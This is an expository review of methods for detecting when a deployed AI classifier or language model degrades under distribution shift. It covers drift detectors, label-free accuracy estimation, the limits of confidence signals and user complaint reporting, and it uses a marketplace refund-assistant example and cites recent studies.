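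Both of these detectors fail if the assistant misreads every new receipt with high confidence. A third test ignores confidence and counts the decisions themselves. Suppose the assistant normally approves 80 percent of the partner's requests, refuses 15 percent and asks for a clearer photo in 5 percent. If it now wrongly refuses another 40 percent, a typical window of 50 decisions contains 20 approvals, 28 refusals and 2 requests for a photo. The chi-squared statistic compares these with the normal counts of 40, 7.5 and 2.5:

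χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 10 + 56 + 0.1 ≈ 66

With three possible decisions, the statistic exceeds 6 by chance only about 5 percent of the time. The test works here because the errors all go in one direction. If the assistant had wrongly approved as many requests as it wrongly refused, the counts would have stayed normal.

None of the three would detect a concept shift, such as an unannounced cut in the partner's refund window, because the assistant's decisions and confidence would not change.

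### Testing the detectors on streams of decisions

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran all three detectors on a decision model, a language model that chooses from a fixed list of options and gives each a probability. Companies use such models to route support tickets or identify what a customer wants. The researchers built artificial streams, each with 200 ordinary items followed by 200 that came partly or wholly from a shifted source. They ran 50 streams for each source at each degree of shift.

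Their CUSUM updated after every decision, with an allowance of 0.5. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test used windows of 25 decisions, and the chi-squared test windows of 50. They set every alarm level by simulation so that at most 5 percent of unshifted streams would trigger a false alarm.

The table shows the percentage of fully shifted streams that each detector caught with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with the average delay, measured in decisions, in brackets. The risk score combines several signs of uncertainty to predict whether the answer is wrong. Input distance is how far an input's internal representation is from those of ordinary inputs.

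| Detector | New subject matter | Requests that fit no option | New mix of right answers | Altered list of options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, highest probability | 97 (22) | 94 (70) | 0 | 8 (88) | 5 |
| CUSUM, risk score | 97 (13) | 98 (2) | 0 | 20 (99) | 3 |
| CUSUM, input distance | 98 (11) | 98 (6) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, risk score | 99 (16) | 96 (10) | 0 | 33 (127) | 7 |
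| Chi-squared, decisions | 94 (10) | 98 (10) | 99 (36) | 64 (89) | 10 |

The choice of detector hardly mattered for new subject matter, such as banking questions or financial tweets. Only the chi-squared test detected a change in how often each answer was the right one, because each input still looked ordinary and the model's confidence did not change. Saeed and colleagues recommend running this test alongside a CUSUM on input distance, since together they cover every kind of change in the table at least partly.

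The altered lists are the closest to brittleness. The researchers reordered the options, reworded them or added a near-duplicate, without changing the task. Even the best detector missed about a third of these streams. The misses would have done little harm with this model, which lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy. The 0.6-billion-parameter model lost about 9 points when the list included a near-duplicate, and its best detector caught 70 percent of streams with altered lists.

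Some detectors became much weaker when half the later items were ordinary. The CUSUM on highest probability caught requests that fit no option in 34 percent of streams, down from 94 percent, and the chi-squared test's detection rate for altered lists fell from 64 to 27 percent. Saeed and colleagues did not test shares of shifted items below 25 percent, while the new receipts make up 2 percent of the marketplace's requests. Their results are therefore more relevant to a monitor that watches only the partner's receipts than to one that watches all requests.

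Some detectors also raised false alarms more often than planned. A rate of 10 percent is only 5 streams out of 50, so chance may explain part of the excess, but the chi-squared test exceeded its target with both models. Even the intended rate would be a burden at scale. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in every 400 decisions, a service that makes 10,000 decisions a day would average more than one false alarm a day.

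After an alarm, the system switched to a stricter threshold for deciding which items to answer. With a fixed threshold, more than 10 percent of the small model's answers were wrong in 98 percent of the streams that changed to exam questions. Switching thresholds reduced that figure to 44 percent for the small model, but only from 100 to 84 percent for the larger one. On requests that fit no option, the small model did worse after the threshold changed.

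### When the inputs change but the answers stay right

A harmless shift may trigger an alarm. In *SHIFT-JEV*, the new mix of correct answers triggered the chi-squared test, but the model was about as accurate on those items as on ordinary ones, or more accurate.

Guan and Zhou (2026) give a clearer example in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*. They tested a model that compares a picture of tissue with two descriptions, one of a tumour and one of normal tissue. The pictures came from five hospitals. Three had the same type of scanner and served as the reference, while the other two each had a different scanner. For each of these two, the researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 pictures and measured how far the batches differed from the reference.

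| | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift, two distance measures | About 25 times normal variation | About 25 times normal variation |
| Input shift, Mahalanobis distance | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in AUROC for tumour against normal | About −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |
| Change in confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Every measure of input shift would have triggered an alarm at both hospitals. By one measure, the shift was larger at the fifth hospital, where the model did slightly better than before.

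Confidence did distinguish the two. Guan and Zhou measured it by how far the predicted probability of a tumour, p, was from an even split:

confidence = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|

A prediction of 0.8 counts as 0.6, and a prediction of 0.5 counts as 0. At the fourth hospital, predictions moved toward 0.5 as performance fell. A second version based on entropy showed the same pattern.

Even so, this evidence comes from two hospitals. The 20 batches came from the same pool of pictures at each hospital, so they aren't 20 independent tests. An indicator unrelated to performance would have moved in the right direction at both hospitals one time in four by chance. The researchers also didn't choose an alarm level in advance and test it on a new site. The result is good evidence that input shift alone is a poor guide to harm, but much weaker evidence that confidence is a reliable guide.

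### Estimating accuracy without labels

To find out whether a change is harmful, an operator needs to know how many decisions are now wrong. Staff could check a large sample, but in some jobs the right answers arrive months later. Three methods are meant to estimate the number of wrong decisions without those answers.

**Reweighting past results.** Suppose the assistant has been wrong on 2 percent of printed receipts and 10 percent of handwritten ones, and the handwritten share rises from 10 to 40 percent. If the error rate for each kind stays the same, the overall rate should now be 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10, or 5.2 percent. Statisticians call this importance weighting. It doesn't work for the partner's new layout, because there are no past examples to reweight.

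It can also mislead when a fault in the data causes the shift. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) used a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. In one test, they added more customers who really used the service less. In another, they imitated a database fault that recorded zero activity for a random half of the customers. Both changes lower the recorded activity, but only the first makes customers more likely to cancel.

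The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations the model finds with the share of its predicted cancellations that are right. Importance weighting was off by 0.01 on average when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the data were faulty. Assuming that nothing had changed was off by only 0.09 when the data were faulty. A competing method, which assumes that the recorded data have changed but the right answers haven't, was off by 0.05 when the data were faulty and by 0.41 when behaviour had changed. An operator who doesn't know whether behaviour has changed or the data are faulty can't tell which estimate to trust.

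**Average confidence** should equal the share of right answers if confidence is well calibrated. The marketplace can compute this estimate from the scores it already has. The estimate's error can't exceed the expected calibration error, because overconfident and underconfident bins partly cancel out in the average.

Saeed and colleagues report calibration errors that show how much this limit can vary. After fine-tuning and rescaling, their larger model had an error of 0.04 on ordinary items, so its average confidence was within 4 percentage points of its accuracy. On financial tweets, it got about 60 percent right with an error of 0.17, so its average confidence could have been as high as 76 percent. The small model without fine-tuning got 28 percent right with an error of 0.58, so its average confidence could have reached 86 percent. The method assumes that calibration carries over to the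 new inputs, and an operator needs labels to check that.

**Disagreement between models.** D'Amour and colleagues' experiments on underspecification showed that models with equal test scores can give different answers on new inputs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use such differences as a warning. Their method has three steps:

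1. Train the last layer of a classifier to produce a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set. Drawing from that range gives many slightly different versions of the classifier.
2. Take a batch of ordinary inputs and find the version that disagrees with the main classifier most often. Record its disagreement rate, and repeat with many batches to learn what is normal.
3. Do the same with a batch of new inputs. Trigger an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is above, say, 90 percent of the normal ones.

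The method shows only whether the classifier has got worse, not how accurate it is. It doesn't need correct answers for the new inputs, or the original training data once the classifier is in use. Its guarantees hold only under assumptions about how the inputs change and how they relate to the correct answers. It would fail if all the versions made the same mistake.

The table gives the share of harmful shifts that the method detected, averaged over ten runs, with the standard deviation.

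| Task | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from another hospital | 0.89 ± 0.20 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Everyday photographs from a newer collection | 0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 0.38 ± 0.19 | 0.25 ± 0.28 | 0.69 ± 0.33 |

Fifty tissue images were enough for near-perfect detection, but the heart disease results varied so much that an operator could hardly rely on a single run. Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. When they trained the model on patients from before 2018 and tested it on later ones, its performance barely changed and the method triggered few alarms. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with progressively more older patients, performance fell and the method detected the drop.

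The measure overlaps with confidence more than you would expect from its name. To get enough variety, the researchers draw an answer from each version at random, according to that version's probabilities, instead of taking its top answer. So an input with a top probability of 0.6 will produce plenty of disagreement even if all the versions are nearly identical. An operator who rents a language model also can't retrain its last layer. The operator could compare the answers of several different models, but Saeed and colleagues cite evidence that decision models and the larger models people use to check them tend to be wrong on the same items.

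### Using a few labels to correct many estimates

A small number of human checks can make up for an unreliable estimate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a second model supply the answers for a large batch of unchecked cases. People check a small random sample, and the second model also answers the cases in that sample. The difference between the people and the model on the sample corrects the estimate for the batch:

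estimated error rate = η × (judged rate, unchecked cases) + (true rate, checked cases) − η × (judged rate, checked cases)

The "judged rate" is the error rate according to the second model, and η (eta) sets how much weight its judgments get.

Suppose staff check 20 of the partner's 200 receipts and find 8 wrong decisions, or 40 percent. The second model flags only 5 of those 8 and no correct decisions, so it flags 25 percent of the 20. It flags 20 percent of the decisions on the other 180 receipts. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 0.20 + 0.40 − 0.25, or 35 percent.

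A biased second model doesn't bias the estimate, because on average its mistakes affect both judged rates equally and cancel out. Using the second model makes the estimate more precise. In this example, the standard error is about 8.5 percentage points, compared with 11 for the 20 human checks alone. Without the second model, the staff would have to check about 33 receipts to get the same precision. If the second model's judgments were unrelated to the truth, the best η would be zero, and the estimate would depend only on the human checks. Zhang and colleagues set η from earlier data as monitoring continues.

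Their monitor averages these estimates from the start of deployment and triggers an alarm when

lower bound on the average error rate > upper bound on the normal error rate + tolerance

The lower bound is low enough to hold at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it continually without raising the risk of a false alarm. The guarantee holds regardless of the second model's quality or the kind of shift, but the checked cases must be a random sample of current ones. If staff checked only complaints or low-confidence decisions, the correction would be wrong.

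The main experiments used 1 checked case and 15 unchecked ones at each time step, and allowed a total false-alarm risk of 25 percent, which is generous. In one experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200, and its average error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The monitor triggered an alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the human checks did so at about step 530. In another, on images that grew noisier, the error rate passed the allowed level at step 600, the monitor triggered an alarm at step 760, and the one using only human checks did so at step 800. A monitor without any labels never triggered an alarm. A better second model reduced the average alarm time, from 509 steps with a 3-billion-parameter model to 450 with GPT-4.1.

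The gain over human checks alone is modest, and both monitors were slow, partly because they average over the whole period since deployment. Suppose the assistant has been wrong on 3 percent of the partner's receipts for 100 days, and then the rate jumps to 40 percent. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average would take 16 days to pass the 8 percent threshold, even if the marketplace knew every true outcome. A monitor that restarts each week would react sooner, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues designed theirs to detect lasting declines in performance, and it seems better suited to confirming a problem than to discovering one.

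### Finding and naming the affected class

If the marketplace already counts low-confidence decisions by shop, the alarm itself names the class. More often, several overlapping classes trigger alarms together, or the alarm comes from a monitor that watches all requests. Staff then have to compare the flagged requests with normal traffic, feature by feature:

| Class | Requests today | Flagged | Rate today | Usual rate |
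|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's receipts | 200 | 60 | 30% | 5% |
| Kitchen appliances | 500 | 50 | 10% | 5% |
| Requests over 300 words | 400 | 36 | 9% | 9% |

Long requests have a high flag rate, but it hasn't changed, so they aren't the cause. The other two classes have rates well above normal. They overlap because the partner sells kettles, and 100 of the day's appliance requests come with its receipts. The other 400 appliance requests have 20 flags, which is the usual 5 percent. The 100 non-appliance requests with the partner's receipts have 30 flags, or 30 percent, so the problem is tied to the partner rather than to appliances.

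This works only if the marketplace records the feature that matters. If the new layout came from a till system that dozens of small shops use, no single shop would stand out. In that case, staff can group the flagged requests by similarity. A model turns each request into a vector, such as the internal representation that Saeed and colleagues use to measure input distance, and a clustering program groups nearby vectors. Someone reads a few requests from each group and writes a rule describing what they share, such as "a loyalty date above the purchase date". A language model can draft the rule. But the requests in a group always have something in command, and it may be unrelated to the failures. Staff should therefore check whether the next day's requests that match the rule are also flagged at a high rate. Using new requests also guards against chance findings, since the worst of 500 classes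 will look bad on any given day.

The name of the class doesn't identify the cause. The shop may have changed its receipts, or the marketplace's own upload software may have started cropping them. Leest and colleagues point out that these causes need different repairs. A real change in the inputs may require retraining the model, while a data fault requires fixing the software that handles the data.

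Finally, staff need to label a sample to find out whether the assistant is often wrong about this class or only often unsure. They should draw it at random from all the partner's receipts, including those the assistant was confident about. Suppose 36 of the 60 flagged decisions are wrong, along with 44 of the 140 unflagged ones. The true error rate is then 40 percent, but a sample of only flagged receipts would suggest 60. A random sample of 50 would contain about 20 errors, which puts the true rate between 28 and 54 percent. That range is wide, but all of it is far above the usual 3 percent, which is enough to justify action. Checking the unflagged receipts also shows that they contain more than half the errors. If the marketplace escalated only flagged receipts, it would miss 44 wrong decisions a day.

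## Whether confidence can be trusted on unfamiliar inputs

The refund assistant makes 80 wrong decisions a day on the new receipts, 44 of them with high confidence, and it could easily make all 80 with high confidence. An assistant that had learned to read the top date on every receipt would repeat the same refusal with high confidence on every run, and neither its semantic entropy nor the count of low-confidence decisions would change. The main objection to relying on output signals is that a model can be wrong, confident and consistent at once. Unfamiliar inputs are a likely place for this, because nobody has corrected the model's mistakes there.

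### Errors that repeat with high confidence

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters gave confident wrong answers to about 22,000 factual questions, before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people prefer. The share of answers that were wrong despite an average token probability of 0.95 or more rose from at most 0.5 percent before post-training to between 2.5 and 9.3 percent afterward. The researchers then drew ten more answers to each question that a post-trained model had gotten wrong with this level of confidence, and in 68 percent of cases the model kept producing the same invented answer. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 before post-training to 0.51 afterward.

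The models' internal states gave no early warning. In one Mistral model, the wrong answer had almost no lead over the alternatives through the first 85 percent of the layers. In the last few layers its lead grew past 4 points, making it about 55 times as likely as the next most likely answer. Confident right answers followed a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues also tried five remedies that need no retraining, including repeated sampling and an entropy threshold. These removed at most about 8 percent of the confident errors while keeping at least 97 percent of the right answers. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, gives a general reason why sampling fails here: it compares a model's answers only with each other, not with outside facts.

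Part of the increase comes from the prompts, which gave the original models worked examples and the post-trained models a chat format. With identical prompts, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the original models. The exact counts are uncertain, because one Qwen model made 1,768 such errors in the main experiment and 924 in a second one under what seem to be the same conditions. The AUROC of 0.51 is far below the 0.76 that Wang and Zhang found for semantic entropy on newer and larger models, so it may be specific to small models and obscure facts.

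The same counts show that token probability kept much of its value. The post-trained models were right on 74 to 90 percent of the answers with a probability of at least 0.95, compared with 22 to 34 percent of the rest. But an operator who escalated every answer below 0.95 would send 60 to 76 percent of all questions to a fallback, and 10 to 26 percent of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

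### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

You might expect a classifier to become less sure as inputs get stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that one large family of classifiers can do the opposite. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes a number on if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. A network that combines such units with weighted sums divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Inside each region, the score for class k is a straight-line function of the input x:

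score of class k = v_k · x + a_k

Multiplying almost any input by a growing number α eventually moves it into a region it never leaves, because there are only finitely many regions. From then on, every score changes in proportion to α, and the gap between one class's score and the others keeps growing.

Suppose that in this last region, the score for "refuse" exceeds the score for "approve" by 0.5α − 2. At α = 4 the scores are equal, and the classifier's confidence is 0.5. At α = 10 the difference is 3 and confidence is 0.95. At α = 20 the difference is 8 and confidence is 0.9997, even though the input is further from anything in the training data. Rescaling the scores doesn't prevent this. If the operator divides them all by 10, confidence still reaches 0.95, but at α = 64 instead of 10.

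The theorem has three conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear throughout.
- No two classes may have identical slopes in the same region, which practically always holds for a trained network.
- It must be possible to scale the input without limit.

Even ordinary images don't meet the last condition, because pixel values have a maximum, and Hein and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images.

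The theorem applies even less to language models. Text can't be scaled up indefinitely, because even an unusual text is made of tokens from a fixed list, each with its own fixed vector. Language models also rescale their internal vectors to a standard size, so a larger vector would not keep raising the scores. Attention isn't piecewise linear either. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that a language model will be confident about a new receipt layout, but it does show that a classifier can learn its training data well without learning to be unsure elsewhere.

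This overconfidence is not inevitable. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from the training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far from all of them. For ordinary image classifiers, they added noise images to the training data and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated sets of real images. Similar training probably wouldn't help the marketplace, because a receipt with two clearly labelled dates looks much more like a normal receipt than noise looks like a photograph.

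### When the right answer changes

Some failures, by definition, leave the outputs unchanged. When the partner cut its refund window from 30 days to 14 without announcing it, the assistant kept receiving the same kinds of receipts and making the same decisions, with the same average confidence of 0.95. Suppose that 30 percent of the partner's requests were for purchases 15 to 30 days old that used to qualify. The assistant's accuracy would then have fallen from 95 percent to about 68 percent, and the marketplace would have found out when the partner declined to pay for the refunds.

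Monitoring software that estimates accuracy from confidence would still report 95 percent. Solozobov describes this as a circularity in confidence-based performance estimation, the best-known open-source method of this kind. The method depends on calibrated confidence, but a change in the correct answers breaks that calibration, so the estimate is typically too high when the operator most needs it.

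*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs is impossible without assumptions about the shift. In the refund example, 5 percent of decisions are wrong if the partner kept its old window, and 32 percent are wrong if it cut the window. The marketplace has the same past labels and new receipts in either case, so any method must return the same estimate, which will be wrong in at least one of them. Leest and colleagues note that most such methods avoid the problem by assuming that the right answer to a given input stays the same.

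The marketplace could keep each partner's refund window in a table and have the assistant look it up. The table would be easy to update, but someone would still have to learn that a partner had changed its window.

### What better calibration does for a threshold

In the agent tests by Rabanser and colleagues, calibration improved in recent models, with Anthropic's Claude models doing particularly well. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Both calibration and discrimination were modestly worse on GAIA's harder tasks.

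Some of the apparent overconfidence came from the benchmark. When the researchers removed τ-bench tasks with faulty answer keys, calibration improved more than any other measure, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

The discrimination scores may also be too low. The published formula counts a pair of tasks as a win only if the successful one has strictly higher confidence, so ties count as losses. These agents rated their own work, and an agent may well give many tasks the same round number. If the software follows the formula, an agent that rated every task at 95 percent would score 0 instead of 0.5. The difference hardly matters to an operator, since a confidence threshold is useless either way.

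Better calibration helps an operator plan for how many tasks will fail. If an agent succeeds on 80 percent of research tasks, for example, about 200 in 1,000 will fail. But a confidence threshold can't identify those failures without good discrimination, meaning that confidence tends to be lower on tasks that fail than on tasks that succeed. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), divides the gap between a real threshold and a perfect one into five sources of error, and shows that calibration alone cannot fix errors in ranking.

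On unfamiliar inputs, a threshold can also be in the wrong place, even if the score still partly ranks right decisions above wrong ones. Among the marketplace's ordinary requests, fewer than 3 percent of the decisions above its threshold are wrong. Among the new receipts, 44 of the 140 decisions above it are wrong, or 31 percent. The score still helps somewhat to separate right decisions from wrong ones, since sorting these receipts only into flagged and unflagged gives an AUROC of about 0.63. But the marketplace set its threshold on other receipts, and the low error rate it measured there doesn't carry over to the new ones.

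### Signals that need training and signals that don't

Two studies tested whether signals keep their discrimination when the inputs change, and both compared a trained signal with plain token probabilities.

Nguyen trained programs to predict a small model's mistakes using only a vector that represented the question. The programs learned which kinds of multiple-choice question are hard, but this was little help on the second test, which used short quiz questions from TriviaQA. More training data probably wouldn't have solved the problem, because the programs had stopped improving even on multiple-choice questions after 250 to 500 examples.

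Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two open models write ten programs for each of several hundred problems. Each model then judged its own programs with a single "yes" or "no", and the researchers tested which programs worked. They also trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts correctness from the model's internal state. They trained it on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and applied it to programs in the other two.

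| What the signal predicts | Model | Trained signal, before and after the shift | Token probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer is right (new question set) | Three small models, average | 0.66 → 0.55 | 0.68 → 0.78 |
| Whether a program works (new programming language) | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.88 → 0.79 | 0.76 → 0.76 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.69 |
| Whether the model's own verdict is right (new programming language) | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.76 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.64 |
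| | gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 → 0.67 | 0.54 → 0.54 |

Token probability looks robust in this table, but neither study tested it on inputs that were unfamiliar to the language model. In the code study, its averages are steady largely because they cover the same scores twice. Token probability needs no training on any language, and both averages give Python, C++ and Java equal weight. TriviaQA was new to Nguyen's trained programs, but it has been public since 2017 and the language models had probably seen much like it. They also answered 55 to 72 percent of its questions correctly, compared with about 36 percent of the multiple-choice questions. The results show that token probability doesn't need retraining for each new kind of input, but not whether it works on kinds of input the language model has never seen.

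Token probability can also be consistently poor. When gpt-oss judged its own programs, its token probability was barely better than chance in every language, while the probe remained much better even after losing a tenth of a point.

The probe did no better than chance after a larger change. When Campos and colleagues trained it on algorithm puzzles and applied it to practical tasks that call on software libraries, its AUROC for the model's verdicts fell to 0.48 with both models. They also copied parts of the internal state from one run into another to look for the part that controls the model's "yes" or "no", then trained another probe on that part alone. With Qwen, this probe's AUROC fell only from 0.76 to 0.73 when the language changed, but with gpt-oss the probe had no significant advantage over other signals. It didn't transfer reliably to the practical tasks either.

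In the same study, a probe that read Qwen's internal state before the model had written any code predicted success about as well as one that read it after the program was finished, with an AUROC of 0.89 for both. This suggests that much of the signal came from the problem rather than the program. When the language changed, every signal was weak at telling good programs from bad ones written for the same problem, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.64. In the marketplace, a signal that mainly detects difficult requests will fail to flag the new receipts if they look like easy ones.

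Agreement among a model's programs for the same problem did no better. It was close to chance for Qwen on the puzzles, at 0.50, and reached 0.66 on the practical tasks. But this measure compares the model's internal states after it writes each program, so comparing what the programs do when they run might work better.

### Long conversations

An input can also become unfamiliar gradually, as a conversation fills with updates and the model's own earlier replies. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) wrote 100-turn conversations in which a user reports events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asks a question at every turn. A separate program kept exact records and supplied the right answers. Şenol set the difficulty for each model in advance so that a decline could not be explained by harder questions.

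All three models answered about 60 percent of questions correctly in the first five turns and about 10 percent after turn 20. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, Şenol also sampled three answers at each turn and computed signals that don't require knowing the correct answer.

| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency: how often the sampled final answers agree | 0.79 | 0.64 |
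| Coherence: how rarely one step of the reasoning contradicts the next | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability: how similar the text of the sampled replies is | 0.94 | 0.98 |

By the end, the model usually gave the same wrong number each time. Stability rose as the model failed, so an operator who took it as a sign that the model was working would have been falsely reassured. Consistency did fall, but mostly after accuracy had already dropped, and between turns 6 and 15 it rose while accuracy halved. Şenol suggests that the model adopts a wrong record of events and then reasons coherently from it. Over turns 21 to 100, the model's accuracy was 65 percent when it received a correct summary of the current state at each turn, compared with 9 percent when it received the full conversation.

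A single conversation is also a short stretch of data. Even if the operator knew every right answer, the smallest drop in accuracy that it could reliably detect in n answers is roughly

(1.64 σ₀ + 0.84 σ₁) / √n

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer, scored 1 or 0, before and after the drop. This allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detection. With 20 answers and a normal accuracy of 80 percent, the drop must be about 24 points. With 20 answers from each of 18 conversations, 5 points are enough. Pooling conversations would make small changes in the other signals easier to detect too, but it would not make stability fall when accuracy does.

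The three models are old or small by current standards, and the test did not include token probabilities or semantic entropy. However, consistency is closely related to semantic entropy, and three samples that agree on a wrong number would indicate high confidence on both measures.

### The defence: a partial signal can be enough

Defenders of output signals can accept nearly all of this, because a signal only needs to be useful, and some signals lose less reliability than others when the inputs change.

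One improvement is to use the change in confidence instead of its level. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that image classifiers' average confidence overestimates their accuracy on new kinds of pictures, but that the drop in confidence is a useful estimate of the drop in accuracy. Suppose staff have found the assistant right on 92 percent of ordinary receipts, where its average confidence is 0.97, and its average confidence on unfamiliar ones is 0.85. That confidence level alone suggests 85 percent accuracy. Subtracting the 12-point drop from 92 gives 80 percent, which allows for the assistant's usual overconfidence. This method gives no warning when the refund window changes, because confidence doesn't drop.

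A better argument is that confidence scores can trigger an alarm even if they miss most individual errors. A threshold catches an error only when the assistant's confidence in that decision is low. An alarm about the partner's receipts would go off if the number of low-confidence decisions rose from its usual 10 a day to about 20. A running-sum chart would detect a smaller rise, of about six extra a day, after four days. If 10 of the day's 80 errors were low-confidence, the marketplace would therefore find out about the problem even if the assistant were completely confident in the other 70, and staff could then send the whole class to a fallback.

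This argument is convincing if every troubled class contains some uncertain errors as well as confident ones, but it fails if some classes produce almost nothing but confident errors. That could happen because the errors in a class often share a cause. For example, an assistant that always reads the top date makes the same mistake on every receipt in the new layout. It may be confident in all 80 errors, which would leave the count at 10.

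The tests under shift don't settle this. Huang and colleagues counted confident errors over whole question sets, and the code study averaged over many problems. Şenol's conversations are the closest example of a silent class, because accuracy collapsed in all of them while the confidence signals barely moved or rose. But they cover only one kind of task, and the signals that compare repeated answers were tested on only one model.

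### Which failures the signals can catch

Whether a signal moves depends largely on the cause of the failure.

| Cause | In the refund example | Effect on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A near tie between two answers | The assistant picks either date from run to run | Token probability is low at the date, and repeated answers disagree |
| Dependence on wording | A reworded request gets a different decision | Repeated answers may agree, but answers to reworded requests differ |
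| A fixed wrong rule | The assistant always reads the top date | Confidence and agreement stay high; the share of refusals may rise |
| A wrong record carried through a conversation | The assistant misreads an early message and builds on it | Little change, or a change in the reassuring direction |
| A changed right answer | The partner cuts its refund window | None |

Output signals are thus good at detecting failures when the model's confidence is low, but they often miss confident errors. Nobody knows how many real failures are of each kind, but an experiment could measure this. Researchers would collect many classes of input that appeared after the tested models' training ended, such as redesigned receipts, forms and data formats, and mix each class into ordinary traffic at a few percent of the total. They would set every threshold and alarm level beforehand, using only ordinary inputs.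 They would then record token probabilities, stated confidence, semantic entropy and the results of perturbation tests, check every decision against the true outcome, and report the results for each class.

The test should measure the share of harmful classes, those in which errors clearly rose, that no signal flagged. It should also include harmless new classes, because a monitor that raised an alarm for every new layout would score perfectly on the harmful ones. If the signals missed one harmful class in 20, the marketplace could reasonably rely on its assistant's outputs for most of its warnings, but if they missed half, it would need someone outside the system to report those failures.

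## The view that users notice first: how complaints are collected and tested

Complaints can reveal failures that don't show in a system's outputs. For example, a customer knows when she bought her kettle, even if the refund assistant confidently gives the wrong date. Dai and colleagues argue that complaints also reveal problems nobody thought to test for, and they want operators to make users' reports a regular part of evaluating AI systems after release.

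The proposed mechanism, aggregated individual reporting, has three components. People affected by the system report specific experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves. Certain results then lead the administrator to act, perhaps by restoring an earlier version or investigating further.

The marketplace needs reports from shops as well as customers. Customers have a reason to complain when the assistant wrongly refuses a refund, but not when it grants one by mistake. When the partner shop cut its refund window, the assistant's errors favoured customers, so only the shop had a reason to object.

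One model for collecting and testing complaints is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of health problems after vaccination. Its staff look for problems that appear unusually often after a particular vaccine, and they have found real side effects this way. Another model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Its reporters are mostly professionals, while reports about an AI system would come largely from the public.

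Reports may achieve little if nobody combines them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has come from patterns in the bureau's complaint database, although academics have found worrying ones. They also know of no public mechanism in mainstream use for AI that has all three components.

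### From 40 complaints to one kind of receipt

Suppose the marketplace receives 120 messages a day through its feedback form. Its staff handle them in five steps:

1. Collect each message with its order number, so that staff can look up the receipt and the assistant's decision.
2. Filter out messages that describe no fault, such as questions about delivery. About 40 a day remain.
3. Group the rest by recorded features, such as shop and product, and by meaning. A clustering program can group complaints in the same way as flagged requests.
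4. Compare the number of complaints in each group with the number expected.
5. Read several complaints from any group that stands out.

The partner shop accounts for 2 percent of requests, so it should account for about 0.8 of the 40 daily complaints. On the first day of the new layout, six arrive. If complaints normally come in independently at an average of 0.8 a day, the chance of six or more in one day is

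1 − Σ e^−0.8 · 0.8^k / k! ≈ 0.0002

where the sum runs over k from 0 to 5. Complaints are so rare that five extra ones stand out, while a daily alarm on low confidence needed about ten extra decisions. The text of a complaint may also name the cause. A customer might write that the assistant took the date she joined the loyalty scheme for the date she bought the kettle.

The expected number is harder to find for groups based on meaning. The marketplace knows what share of requests comes from each shop, but it has to estimate from past complaints what share of complaints would normally mention a wrong date. For a completely new group, there are no past complaints to use. A handful of complaints about something nobody has mentioned before is worth reading even without a test.

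### Why daily checks need a special threshold

If the marketplace watches 500 classes of this size, chance alone will produce six complaints in one of them about every 11 days, even though the probability for any single class is only 0.0002.

Checking repeatedly has a similar effect. A test with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each day has a 97 percent chance of at least one in a year. Testing the running total of complaints each day instead makes false alarms accumulate more slowly, but with an ordinary fixed significance level, one will still eventually occur.

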